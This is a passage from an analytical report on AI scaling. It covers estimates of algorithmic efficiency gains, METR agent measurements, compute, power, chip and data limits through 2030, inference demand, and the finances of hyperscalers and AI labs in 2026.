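| 60 times | 72% |

The estimates differ by a factor of twenty, but under all of them both compute and methods matter a great deal. The shares are again percentages of logarithms.

Ho and colleagues' calculation shows why the estimates differ so much. They measure how much capability rises with compute alone by comparing models in the same family, which a developer trained with the same methods at different sizes. They then attribute the rest of the progress at the frontier to better methods. They had enough data for only three families, all from Meta. Two imply that efficiency improves four- or fivefold a year, but the third, LLaMA 3.1, implies twentyfold, because extra compute seems to have helped those models less. They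 don't know why, and their full range is 1 to 50 times a year.

The estimate also depends on which models the analysis includes. If it tracks the most efficient models of each period instead of the most capable, the central estimate rises from 6 to 9. Ho and colleagues also leave out *distilled* models, which are small models that learn from the outputs of larger ones. A distilled model appears very efficient because its own training takes little compute, but someone had to train the larger model first. An analyst who asks only how little compute developers need to match last year's best model will include distilled models and get a higher estimate.

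The NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train the same small language model as fast as possible on standard hardware, offers a more direct measurement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two since May 2024, a 33-fold gain over 82 recorded steps. If that took about two years, the gain is nearly sixfold a year, close to Ho and colleagues' central figure. But the volunteers were optimising one small model for one task, and some of their tricks may not work on frontier models.

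All these calculations treat compute and methods as separate causes, although developers use compute to find better methods. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models to discover that, for the same compute, smaller models trained on more data work better. The discovery appears in the statistics as a gain in efficiency, since Chinchilla needed no more compute than Gopher, but it would have been impossible without the compute for those experiments. Laboratories now spend more on research computing than on final training runs, so better methods may depend heavily on compute.

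Some methods may also save compute only on large runs. A technique might save nothing on a run of 10²¹ FLOP but 90% on a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. A laboratory with a small budget could neither discover it nor benefit from it. Ho and colleagues assume that gains are equal at all scales because they lack the data to test whether they differ.

A freeze on compute would therefore probably slow the improvement in methods as well, though the size of the effect can't be estimated from the historical figures. The NanoGPT record suggests that improvement wouldn't stop altogether, since each experiment there takes minutes and much of the input is people's time. METR estimates that a 1% speedup took about 16 hours of human work, most of it on ideas that failed. Chinese developers have also built strong models with less compute than their American rivals. OpenAI's researchers, however, evidently value a given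 percentage of their compute more than the same percentage of their colleagues. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a survey in which the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's staff, or alternatively 30% of its compute, to keep the best coding agents for three months.

Those agents make it even harder to separate gains from compute and gains from methods, because they run on chips themselves. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, at list prices. If an agent finds a better training method, analysts will credit the gain to methods, even though the agent's work was done with compute.

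METR investigated Anthropic from inside and estimated that the company's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, from the newsletter thezvi, gives METR's range for the speed-up as roughly 1.3 to 3. METR thought AI-assisted research was probably responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026. But Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Anthropic had METR redact some of the most important evidence, so outsiders can't settle how much each factor contributed.

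### Reinforcement learning, inference and GPT-5

Hoffmann's formula covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now follow this stage with *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Reinforcement learning is the main method for producing reasoning models, and it works best when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming.

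Reasoning also raises the compute needed for each answer. A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it writes, so one with 70 billion parameters needs 7 × 10¹³ FLOP for an answer of 500 tokens. If it first writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, it needs about 20 times as much. Developers can improve results after training by paying for longer reasoning or more attempts.

GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released about half a year apart in 2025, show how much this changed the role of training compute. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI has not published either figure. Yet Ho and colleagues put GPT-5 at 2.65 on their scale and GPT-4.5 at 2.09, a difference equal to about a year of progress at the frontier. At the average return to compute they measured in Meta's models, a gain that large would have required roughly 28 times the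 training compute. Even o1, an earlier reasoning model, scored above GPT-4.5.

This is strong evidence against using the size of the training run as a measure of capability. It is much weaker evidence that compute matters less overall, because OpenAI's total computing power still grew severalfold that year. GPT-5's score of 2.65 is also for its high-effort setting, in which it reasons at length and uses more compute per answer.

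The rapid gains from reinforcement learning may be partly temporary. A developer that devotes 1% of its training compute to reinforcement learning can increase that amount 50-fold without buying more chips, but one that already devotes half can only double it. After that, the compute used for reinforcement learning can grow no faster than total training compute, so progress could slow even if the method works as well as ever.

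Extra inference has limits too. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per attempt, covering computing and operating costs, to improve the NanoGPT record as it stood in March 2026. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made training faster by about 1% and 1.5%. The apparent gains of two older models were noise. METR also calculated the budget at which each model and a human would achieve equal improvements. The highest for any model was $3,300, above which a human would achieve more for the same money. Agents were good value for small, cheap improvements, but progress did not grow in proportion to spending.

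### Are the returns shrinking?

Returns to compute are clearly diminishing in one sense. Capability on Ho and colleagues' scale rises by a fixed amount each time compute is multiplied by a fixed factor, so each equal gain requires more compute than the last. Models without reasoning improved by only 6 index points a year even though training costs grew rapidly, and sceptics can reasonably take this as a sign that simply making models larger was becoming less effective.

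But equal steps on the index may not be equally valuable. Naam notes that, among the models METR tested, about five index points corresponded to a doubling of the task length that a model completes 80% of the time. At 14 points a year, task length would grow about sevenfold a year, faster than training compute. The returns aren't shrinking if a model's economic value is proportional to the length of the tasks it can do, but they are shrinking fast if each doubling adds the same value. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure can settle this, because none has units that always represent the same amount of improvement.

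It is easier to check whether progress per year has slowed, and the 2026 results provide little sign that it has. Extending the trend that Ho and colleagues fitted in 2025 forward from GPT-5 gives a time horizon of about 27 hours for September 2026. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that month, has a time horizon of about a working week on METR's new suite. The trend was based on a suite with different tasks, so Astra may not be ahead of it, but it doesn't appear to be far behind. These results undermine predictions that AI had already reached a plateau. They don't refute the claim that each advance is getting more expensive, because developers increased their spending throughout.

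Results from real work are less impressive. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. These are large gains in seven months, but they imply a 50% horizon of a few hours, not a week. At 80% success, Naam puts the horizon at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. Naam also argues that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict.

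Part of the gap comes from how the two methods measure time. METR's tasks are timed on skilled programmers who are new to the problem, while a company's researchers know their own systems and may do the same job up to ten times faster. This can't fully explain the gaps of 33 and 41 times that Naam finds. The rest is probably due to the kind of task. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that METR's original tasks were all automatically scorable, which is where reinforcement learning works best. Real assignments are often vague and connected to other work.

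METR's November suite includes some tasks that depend on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI capability, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. More compute has so far produced the largest gains on tasks where success is easy to check. Those tasks don't include choosing what to research next, a skill AI systems would need in order to improve themselves without human direction.

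## Engineering studies of how far compute can grow by 2030

Even if more compute keeps improving AI, training runs may not be physically possible at the scale that recent trends imply. Engineering studies assess this by estimating the chips, power, data and network connections that a run of a given size would need, and comparing them with what industry could supply. Whether investors will pay for such runs is a separate question.

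Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* appeared in 2024, when training compute was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, training runs would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4. For each possible limit on this growth, the researchers projected the supply in 2030, estimated how much of it one company could devote to a single run, and calculated the largest run this would allow. Nearly every input was uncertain, so they gave each one a range and repeated the calculation with many combinations of values. The table shows the resulting 80% intervals.

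| Limit | Supply available to one run | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Communication delays between chips | not applicable | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

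Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, and that developers would run short of power first and chips second. The estimate is rough, since at the low end of the range for power, the largest possible run is a tenth of that size.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) gives a similar figure, about 10²⁹ FLOP. Google DeepMind, which has an interest in the answer, commissioned the report, though Epoch AI says the conclusions are its own. The report mostly extends past trends and looks for reasons they might break. It also draws on Epoch AI's earlier research, so its agreement with the 2024 study isn't independent confirmation. The full report estimates that the necessary cluster would cost about $200 billion, while the summary, Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, gives only a figure of more than $100 billion.

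Neither target requires growth to continue at its recent pace. To get from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025 to 10²⁹ by the end of 2030, record training compute has to grow by a factor of about 2.6 a year. At the recent rate of fivefold a year, it would reach 10²⁹ in late 2028.

### From 10²⁹ FLOP to chips and gigawatts

A few assumptions, most of them from the 2024 study, turn 10²⁹ FLOP into a list of requirements:

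1. **Speed.** An H100 can perform 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 8-bit precision, and training achieves 40% of that. Each chip therefore does 8 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.
2. **Duration.** The run lasts six months, or about 15.8 million seconds. One H100 completes 1.26 × 10²² operations in that time, so the run needs about 8 million H100-equivalents.
3. **Power per chip.** An H100 draws 700 watts. The rest of the server, the network and the cooling raise this to about 1,700 watts, so 8 million H100s would need 13.5 gigawatts.
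4. **Efficiency.** Chips in 2030 do four times as much work per watt as the H100, which cuts the requirement to 3.4 gigawatts.
5. **Data.** The developer uses 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla. The model then has 29 trillion parameters and needs about 580 trillion tokens.

The length of a training run matters a great deal. Epoch AI cites reports that frontier runs have settled at around two months, the bottom of the two-to-nine-month range that the 2024 study assumed.

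| | Six-month run | Two-month run |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 8 million | 24 million |
| Power at the H100's efficiency | 13.5 gigawatts | 40 gigawatts |
| Power at four times that efficiency | 3.4 gigawatts | 10 gigawatts |

The two-month figure matches the 10 gigawatts that *AI in 2030* gives for the largest runs. The 2024 study projected only 6 gigawatts for a run twice as large, probably because it assumed runs would become three times as long.

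The efficiency assumption looks reasonable so far. If cooling and other overheads add 30% to the IT power of Colossus 2, the site uses about 1,080 watts per H100-equivalent. Hardware would have to become 2.5 times as efficient to reach the 425 watts assumed here, which would take just under four years at the 28% annual improvement in the 2024 study.

Eight million H100-equivalents is many more than any developer had at the end of 2025, when OpenAI was using about 1.74 million. If OpenAI's compute tripled every year, it would have 8 million by the middle of 2027 and 32 million in the second half of 2028, when the run would need only a quarter of its chips.

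### Electricity and grid connections

The 2024 study estimated that all American data centres together had about 40 gigawatts of capacity, and that 15% annual growth would bring this to 90 gigawatts by 2030. Other uses would need 60 gigawatts, leaving 30 gigawatts for AI. If the leading company held a third of that and put 80% of its share into one training run, the run would have about 8 gigawatts.

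AI capacity has grown much faster than projected. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that AI data centres worldwide had about 30 gigawatts of capacity in the last quarter of 2025. Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, so this estimate implies that the country already had at least half of the AI capacity projected for 2030. Differences in measurement may explain part of the gap. An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training*, put American AI capacity at 5 gigawatts and assumed that this was half the world total.

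If data centres draw 60–80% of their capacity on average, 30 gigawatts of capacity would use 160–210 terawatt-hours a year. Epoch AI cites an International Energy Agency estimate that all American data centres used about 200 terawatt-hours in 2022, or 4% of the country's electricity demand. At that rate, AI would already be using 0.7–0.9% of the world's electricity. *AI in 2030* projected 1.2% for 2030, which now looks too low.

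Anthropic, which needs the power itself, expects the US AI sector to require at least 50 gigawatts by 2028. *Securing Full Stack U.S. Leadership in AI*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS based on research supported by OpenAI, estimates that data centres will add 40–90 gigawatts to US power demand by 2030, at a total capital cost of about $2 trillion. CSIS modelled its scenarios on earlier investment booms, including the dot-com boom and the Second Industrial Revolution, and assumed almost unlimited demand for AI compute.

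According to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in*, the main constraint on powering American data centres is connecting them and new power plants to the grid. Grid operators have to study how each connection would change the flow of electricity, and they have a long backlog of these studies. The median wait for a power plant to connect has grown from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months.

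Equipment is also scarce. The 2024 study allowed up to two years for transformer delivery, but NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* reports waits of four to five years. It also reports that the utility AEP Ohio has paused all new data-centre connections, and that nearly half of the 12 gigawatts of American data-centre capacity planned for 2026 faces delay or cancellation. That last figure combines late projects with abandoned ones, so it is a poor measure of how much capacity the country will lose.

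Experts disagree about whether the United States has electricity to spare. CSIS says the power sector has essentially none, and its paper *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* calls electricity the tightest limit on American computing capacity. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out* describes a Duke University study which found that the existing system could power large additions of data centres. Both views can be partly right, because utilities build for the hours of highest demand. The United States has about 1,200 gigawatts of generating capacity but produced only 477 gigawatts on average in 2023. Some of the gap is due to intermittent sun and wind, and some of the rest is available only outside peak hours. Data centres that can reduce their demand during peak hours, or switch to their own generators, will find this spare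 capacity easier to use.

Developers can also afford to build their own supply. Epoch AI calculated that new gas plants with carbon capture, and the electricity they produce, would add about 20% to the cost of H100s, rising to 40% by 2030 because chips get cheaper faster than they get more efficient. Developers can build gas and solar plants in under two years once they have permits, and the United States added an average of 25 gigawatts of gas capacity a year between 2000 and 2010. Ho, Edelman and colleagues argued in a December 2025 newsletter, listed on Epoch AI's energy page, that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. The growth of the largest sites supports this argument so far. If the record for power capacity at a single site keeps doubling every ten months, it will pass 5 gigawatts, the top of the 2024 study's range for 2030, in the second half of 2028.

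That would still require many difficult projects to finish on time. The American sites of OpenAI's Stargate programme are due to exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029, but only 0.3 gigawatts were operating in April 2026.

### Chips and memory

Chipmakers need silicon wafers from advanced factories (*fabs*), high-bandwidth memory, and *advanced packaging*, the process that joins processors and memory into one unit. In 2024, packaging and memory were scarcer than wafers. The 2 million Nvidia H100 chips expected that year would have used only about 5% of the relevant production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them. Epoch AI used suppliers' plans and forecasts to project that annual production of AI chips would grow by 30% to 100% a year.

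The study also assumed that new chips would get 44% faster each year. Together these figures imply that the computing power sold each year would grow 1.9 to 2.9 times annually. The measured rate since 2024, about 2.5 times, is in the upper half of this range. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports, for example, that Broadcom shipped 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and that the computing power shipped doubled because the chips were also more powerful on average.

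Chip supply is ahead of the 2024 study's central projection, in which a single training run could use 100 million H100-equivalents by 2030. That would be about a quarter of the world's stock, which implies a total of nearly 400 million. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold each year, the stock will reach that level in early 2029.

The CSIS estimate also looks cautious. CSIS expected American data centres to need 80–160 million H100-equivalents by 2030 and thought this would require chip manufacturing to grow by 72–96% a year, with no supply chain delays. If the present sales trend continues, the world will have over 130 million by the end of 2027, most of them probably in the United States.

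A memory shortage could still make these projections wrong. In 2024 suppliers had already sold almost all the high-bandwidth memory they would make until 2026, and they were increasing output partly by converting production lines for ordinary memory. SK Hynix, the largest supplier, expected demand to grow 60% a year, while one analyst firm expected production to grow 45%. If chips get 44% faster each year, increasing computing power 2.5-fold each year requires about 74% more chips annually. Newer chips also use more memory. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB300s holds 20.7 terabytes, compared with 13.4 for the same number of GB200s.

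Memory's share of chip costs has risen since 2024, which is consistent with a shortage, though part of the rise is because chips now carry more memory. The shortage seems to have made AI computing capacity more expensive without stopping its growth. Worldwide capacity still rose 2.6-fold in the latest year measured.

### Training data

The run in the worked example needs 580 trillion tokens. The largest known training sets in 2024 had about 15 trillion, and Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web contained around 500 trillion, excluding duplicates. A developer who trained on all of it once could train a model with about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, slightly short of the target.

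Images and video could add the equivalent of another 400 trillion tokens. This estimate is very rough, because it treats each image or second of video as worth 22 text tokens, when the plausible range is 2 to 290. It is also unclear how much visual data improves a model's reasoning. Developers can train on the same data several times, but they discard much of what they collect because it is poor quality.

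*AI in 2030* argued that the usual sources of human-written text would probably soon run out. Training sets had been growing 2.7 times a year, fast enough to use up public text before 2030 and possibly before 2027. The paper predicted that *synthetic data*, which AI models generate, would fill the gap. For example, DeepSeek's R1 probably needed only tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems for its reasoning training, and it generated trillions of tokens of attempted solutions from them.

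AI services can now generate enough text for training. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that Google's services produce about 130 million tokens a second. At that rate, they take about a month and a half to generate as much text as the indexed web holds. Most of this output would make poor training data, however. Synthetic data works best when a computer can check the answers, and a model trained on too much unchecked output may get worse. Generating and checking the data also takes compute. The 2024 study suggested that using synthetic data could double the compute needed for a training run, in which case a budget of 10²⁹ FLOP would support a run of only 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

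Developers now publish so little about their training data that outsiders can't tell whether a lack of data has begun to limit the largest runs. The 2024 study gives a wider range for data than for any other limit, and evidence from 2026 has barely narrowed that range.

### Splitting one run across several sites

A developer that cannot get enough power in one place can train a model across several sites. Each site processes part of a batch of data and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The sites then combine their results, update the model and start on the next batch. Google used more than one data centre to train its Gemini Ultra model.

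The distance between data centres does little to limit the size of a training run. Epoch AI considered a hypothetical 11,000-kilometre fibre loop linking the main American data-centre regions. Signals would take about 110 milliseconds per update, which allows 240 million updates in 300 days. With 60 million tokens in each batch, this would allow a training run of about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

Network capacity is more restrictive. For a model with 16 trillion parameters, exchanging results through a single top switch from 2024 would take about 5 seconds per update and limit the training run to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. But developers can install many switches and fibres in parallel, which would cost little compared with the chips. The study projected enough capacity by 2030 for a run of at least 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

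In a later report, summarised on its energy page, Epoch AI outlines a 10-gigawatt training run split across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but it expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first. Reinforcement learning makes training easier to split, because separate sites can generate the attempted solutions that a model trains on.

### Do longer projects force a slowdown?

In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argue that larger projects may take longer to complete even when every input is available. They reason that investors won't risk a thousandfold increase in compute all at once, because they don't know what it will earn. Investors will pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, see how the resulting products sell, and then decide on the next step. How soon they can decide depends on the *lead time* between planning a project and deploying the resulting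 model.

| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Have a fab significantly upgraded | $30 billion | 2 years |
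| Have a new advanced fab built | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Edelman and Ho estimate that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time, although they also mention eight months. OpenAI had over $15 billion of compute in 2025, and Edelman and Ho estimate that its stock was growing by a factor of 2.2 a year. At that pace, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but lengthening lead times would push the date to about 2035. Adding a year just once for each tenfold increase would delay the cluster by only about two years. The rest of the delay accumulates over successive rounds of investment, which makes the date sensitive to small changes in the assumptions.

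One reply is that developers build large sites in phases, so they can use the first buildings and show investors some results while work continues on the others. xAI completed its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, compared with the usual one to two years. Developers can also use off-grid generators to avoid waiting for a grid connection, and apply for permits before they have all the money. Edelman and Ho acknowledge most of these possibilities but don't think they will be enough to prevent a slowdown.

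Phased building helps less with fabs, which take years to start producing chips. But chipmakers supply the whole industry and can start a fab before any one developer needs its entire output. So the $300 billion threshold for one developer is a poor guide to when new fabs become necessary. The four biggest hyperscalers together plan to spend more than twice that much on all their capital projects in 2026.

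Growth has so far been faster than Edelman and Ho assumed. OpenAI's power capacity tripled in 2025, and its compute spending was on course to triple in 2026. This doesn't refute them, because much of the capacity that opened in 2026 came from projects begun a year or more earlier. They also expected developers could maintain fivefold growth in training runs for another year or two by devoting more of their chips to training.

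*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum essay, forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, around the time natural text runs out. The largest training run could still reach roughly 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030 if its compute grew fivefold a year until the end of 2027 and about 1.6-fold a year after that. Such a slowdown would mainly affect how much compute, and perhaps capability, developers gain in the 2030s.

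### Demand for inference

Training runs also compete with customers for chips. To estimate how many customers the world's chips could serve, Epoch AI imagined that all 3.4 million Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 were running Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. These chips provide about 40% of the world's AI computing power.

A model first processes the whole prompt in parallel, at a speed limited mainly by how fast the chips do arithmetic. It then writes its answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chips must fetch the parameters from memory, along with stored calculations about all the earlier text, so this stage depends mainly on memory speed. When the chips serve many users at once, each fetch of the parameters serves all of them, but the stored calculations are separate for each user and grow with the length of the text.

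After adjusting the theory to fit 111 benchmark tests, Epoch AI estimated that the chips could write 20 billion tokens a second for prompts of 8,000 tokens. For prompts of 128,000 tokens, which are more typical of long coding sessions, the figure falls to 500 million. Capacity was growing about 3.4 times a year. Customers' token use was growing about tenfold a year, according to Google's own figures and an outside estimate for all providers.

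The growth rates alone don't show that a shortage is imminent. The outside estimate of worldwide use, about 5 billion tokens a second, includes prompts. If prompts are eight times as long as answers, models write only about 560 million tokens a second, and the chips could produce 36 times as many. At current growth rates, demand would take over three years to catch up. Coding demand is much closer to the limit. Epoch AI estimates that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Apple or Meta, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The upper figure is eight times what the chips could supply with the longest prompts.

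Epoch AI acknowledges that these estimates are highly uncertain. Token counts combine usage of large models and small ones, which need far less compute per token, so tenfold growth in tokens may mean much less than tenfold growth in demand for chips. Newer figures also show capacity for AI agents growing 4.6-fold in a year, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

There were signs that compute was scarce in 2026. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that Anthropic made subscribers' limits run out faster at peak hours, and that OpenAI began closing its video service Sora while use of its coding assistant surged. Sora's closure may have had other causes, but the 30% rise in chip rental prices in the first months of the year also suggests that demand was growing faster than supply.

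Epoch AI expects developers to expand training and inference together, because a better-trained model needs less inference to produce results of the same quality. When chips are scarce, though, a larger training run means turning away more paying customers. The 3.4 million chips in the inference calculation have the computing power of about 8 million H100s, enough to complete a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP in six months.

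## Company accounts and markets: whether the money will keep coming

Serving customers uses chips that training runs also need, but revenue from those customers is supposed to pay for the chips. Computing hardware becomes outdated within a few years, so its owners have to earn back the price quickly. If they stop expecting to earn it back, construction will slow even where there are enough chips and electricity.

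### What the hardware has to earn

Suppose companies spend $1 trillion on hardware that lasts five years, and their investors want a return of 10% a year. The hardware then has to earn as much each year as the repayments on a five-year loan:

**yearly payment = K × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)**

K is the price, r the required return and n the number of years. Here the payment is $264 billion a year, which has to come out of the revenue left after electricity, staff and other running costs. If those costs take 40% of revenue, the other 60% must cover the payment, so revenue has to be $440 billion a year.

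| Assumptions | Revenue needed each year |
|---|---|
| As above | $440 billion |
| Hardware lasts three years | $670 billion |
| Hardware lasts seven years | $342 billion |
| Running costs take 60% of revenue | $660 billion |
| 35% of the money goes on buildings that last 20 years | $354 billion |

The last row, which uses Alphabet's split between data centres and equipment, is probably the closest to what hyperscalers do.

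The formula assumes that hardware earns the same amount every year, but older chips usually earn less as better ones arrive. If earnings fell by 25% a year, the $1 trillion of hardware in the first row would need about $680 billion of revenue in its first year and $215 billion in its fifth. A company that builds before customers arrive therefore loses the years when its hardware could earn the most.

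### How much revenue there is

The table gives revenue for the third quarter of 2026 and the same figure multiplied by four.

| Business | Third quarter | Annual rate | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | $46.0 billion | $184 billion | 39% in a year |
| Microsoft Azure | $33.2 billion | $133 billion | 48% in a year |
| Google Cloud | $30.7 billion | $123 billion | 103% in a year |
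| Anthropic | about $17 billion | $68 billion | 47% in a quarter |
| OpenAI | $10 billion | $40 billion | nearly 50% in a quarter |

The three cloud divisions together bring in about $440 billion a year, which matches the revenue that $1 trillion of hardware needs, but much of this money pays for ordinary websites, databases and office software. AI is a small part of AWS. Amazon said in July that its AI cloud business had passed an annual rate of $25 billion, according to Mint's *Amazon's cloud business grows 39%, but $42 billion in cash flows out* (2026).

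A fairer test compares new revenue with new investment. The three divisions' revenue grew by 56% in a year, which added about $157 billion at an annual rate, not all of it from AI. Another year of growth at that pace would add about $245 billion. For all of the four big hyperscalers' 2026 capex to pay for itself, that year's spending alone would have to bring in $260–320 billion of revenue a year.

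AI revenue doesn't yet cover the cost of the build-out, though the gap looks smaller than sceptics sometimes suggest. Much of the hardware has only just arrived or doesn't yet have a building to house it. Some of it also earns money outside cloud services. Meta (2026) reported that AI was already bringing in substantial extra advertising revenue through better recommendations, but didn't give an amount.

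Adding the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to the cloud total would count some money twice, because both companies pay cloud providers out of their revenue. Microsoft's ties to OpenAI brought it $10 billion in the quarter, as much as OpenAI's entire revenue, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* (2026). OpenAI can afford bills on this scale only because investors keep funding it, so part of the cloud companies' growth comes from investors rather than from people who use AI.

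OpenAI is losing far more money than Anthropic. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) puts OpenAI's operating loss for the quarter at $10.9 billion, slightly more than its revenue, and Anthropic's at $567 million. Anthropic's revenue therefore nearly covers all its spending on computing, research and staff. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently, and that Anthropic's growth slowed from more than 140% in the second quarter to 47% in the third.

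OpenAI's revenue is harder to determine. Blake's *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (2026) reports that the press put it at an annual rate of about $70 billion in September, but that the figure later fell to $50 billion, partly because of different accounting. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that the rate had not changed in the two months to the end of November, and that quarterly performance was nearly 20% below OpenAI's own projections. A full quarter at that rate would bring in $12.5 billion, 25% more than the quarter before. That would be fast growth for almost any company, but it is half OpenAI's previous pace.

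### Cash flow in the third quarter of 2026

Press reports often confuse quarterly and twelve-month figures for free cash flow. Amazon's headline figure covers the past twelve months, while those of Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft cover only the quarter. Amazon (2026) reported an outflow of $42.4 billion for the twelve months to September. *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026) compares this with a $7.6 billion outflow "in the prior quarter", but the $7.6 billion figure also covered twelve months.

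*Amazon Craters As Cash Burn Explodes, Weak Guide* (2026), a post from the finance blog Zero Hedge republished by Freedom Bunker, puts Amazon's cash outflow for the third quarter at $33.5 billion. The source is weak, but the figure is plausible because Amazon's twelve-month total worsened by $34.8 billion between June and September, which fits if the company roughly broke even in the third quarter of 2025.

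| Company | Cash from operations | Cash capex | Free cash flow for the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $42.4 billion | $75.9 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | $42.3 billion | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | $32.8 billion | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $58.0 billion | $39.4 billion | +$18.6 billion |
| Total | $175.5 billion | $201.6 billion | −$26.1 billion |

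Some one-off items affect these figures. IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026) notes that Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European fine during the quarter and built up an inventory of its TPU chips for sale. Late deliveries kept Microsoft's capex below plan, which improved its figure. Even so, CNA's *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens* reports that the second quarter of 2026 was Alphabet's first with negative free cash flow in 22 years as a public company.

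A company can have negative free cash flow and still make a profit. Amazon made a net profit of $20.7 billion in the quarter, because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over its useful life instead of deducting it all at once. Amazon has also recovered from negative free cash flow before. Its twelve-month total was −$23.5 billion in June 2022, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Just Reported $42B in Negative Free Cash Flow* (2026), and peaked at $52.9 billion in mid-2024. But the current outflow is larger, and the company plans to spend more next year.

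### Borrowing, share sales and the fall in share prices

The companies are filling the gap by borrowing and selling shares. Amazon took on $48.1 billion of new long-term debt in the quarter. Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of bonds and $12.4 billion of shares, more than four times its cash shortfall, and ended the quarter with $265 billion in cash and securities. Meta is creating a new class of non-voting shares, partly to raise capital. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to the Italian outlet LaC News24 (2026).

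Shareholders reacted badly to the October results. Alphabet's shares had their worst day ever, falling about 12%, and the company lost nearly $500 billion in market value. Amazon's fell about 7% in late trading, and Meta's had fallen 10% since its results the week before. Microsoft's rose at first but finished the next day slightly down.

The trouble was partly in the older businesses that pay for AI. *Big tech's $750 billion AI bet faces strain with slowing core growth* (Love and Soper, 2026) reports that Google earns less from searches in AI Mode, its chatbot version of the search engine. Search revenue grew 12% in the quarter, down from 19% in the first quarter of the year. Amazon's advertising and online shops also grew slowly, partly because the company had moved its Prime Day sale to an earlier quarter. If AI products reduce search advertising revenue before they earn enough to replace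 it, Alphabet will have less cash to invest in AI just as its spending rises.

Lenders are becoming more selective too. Insuring a lender against default through credit default swaps now costs more for much of the industry's debt, according to CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*. Oracle has promised to raise no more than $20 billion of additional financing for AI through its 2030 financial year, and expects its capex to peak this financial year and next.

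### Spending forecasts for 2027 and beyond

Amazon, Alphabet and Meta say they will keep investing heavily in 2027, but none has given a total. Outside forecasts cover different groups of companies and come from firms with different interests.

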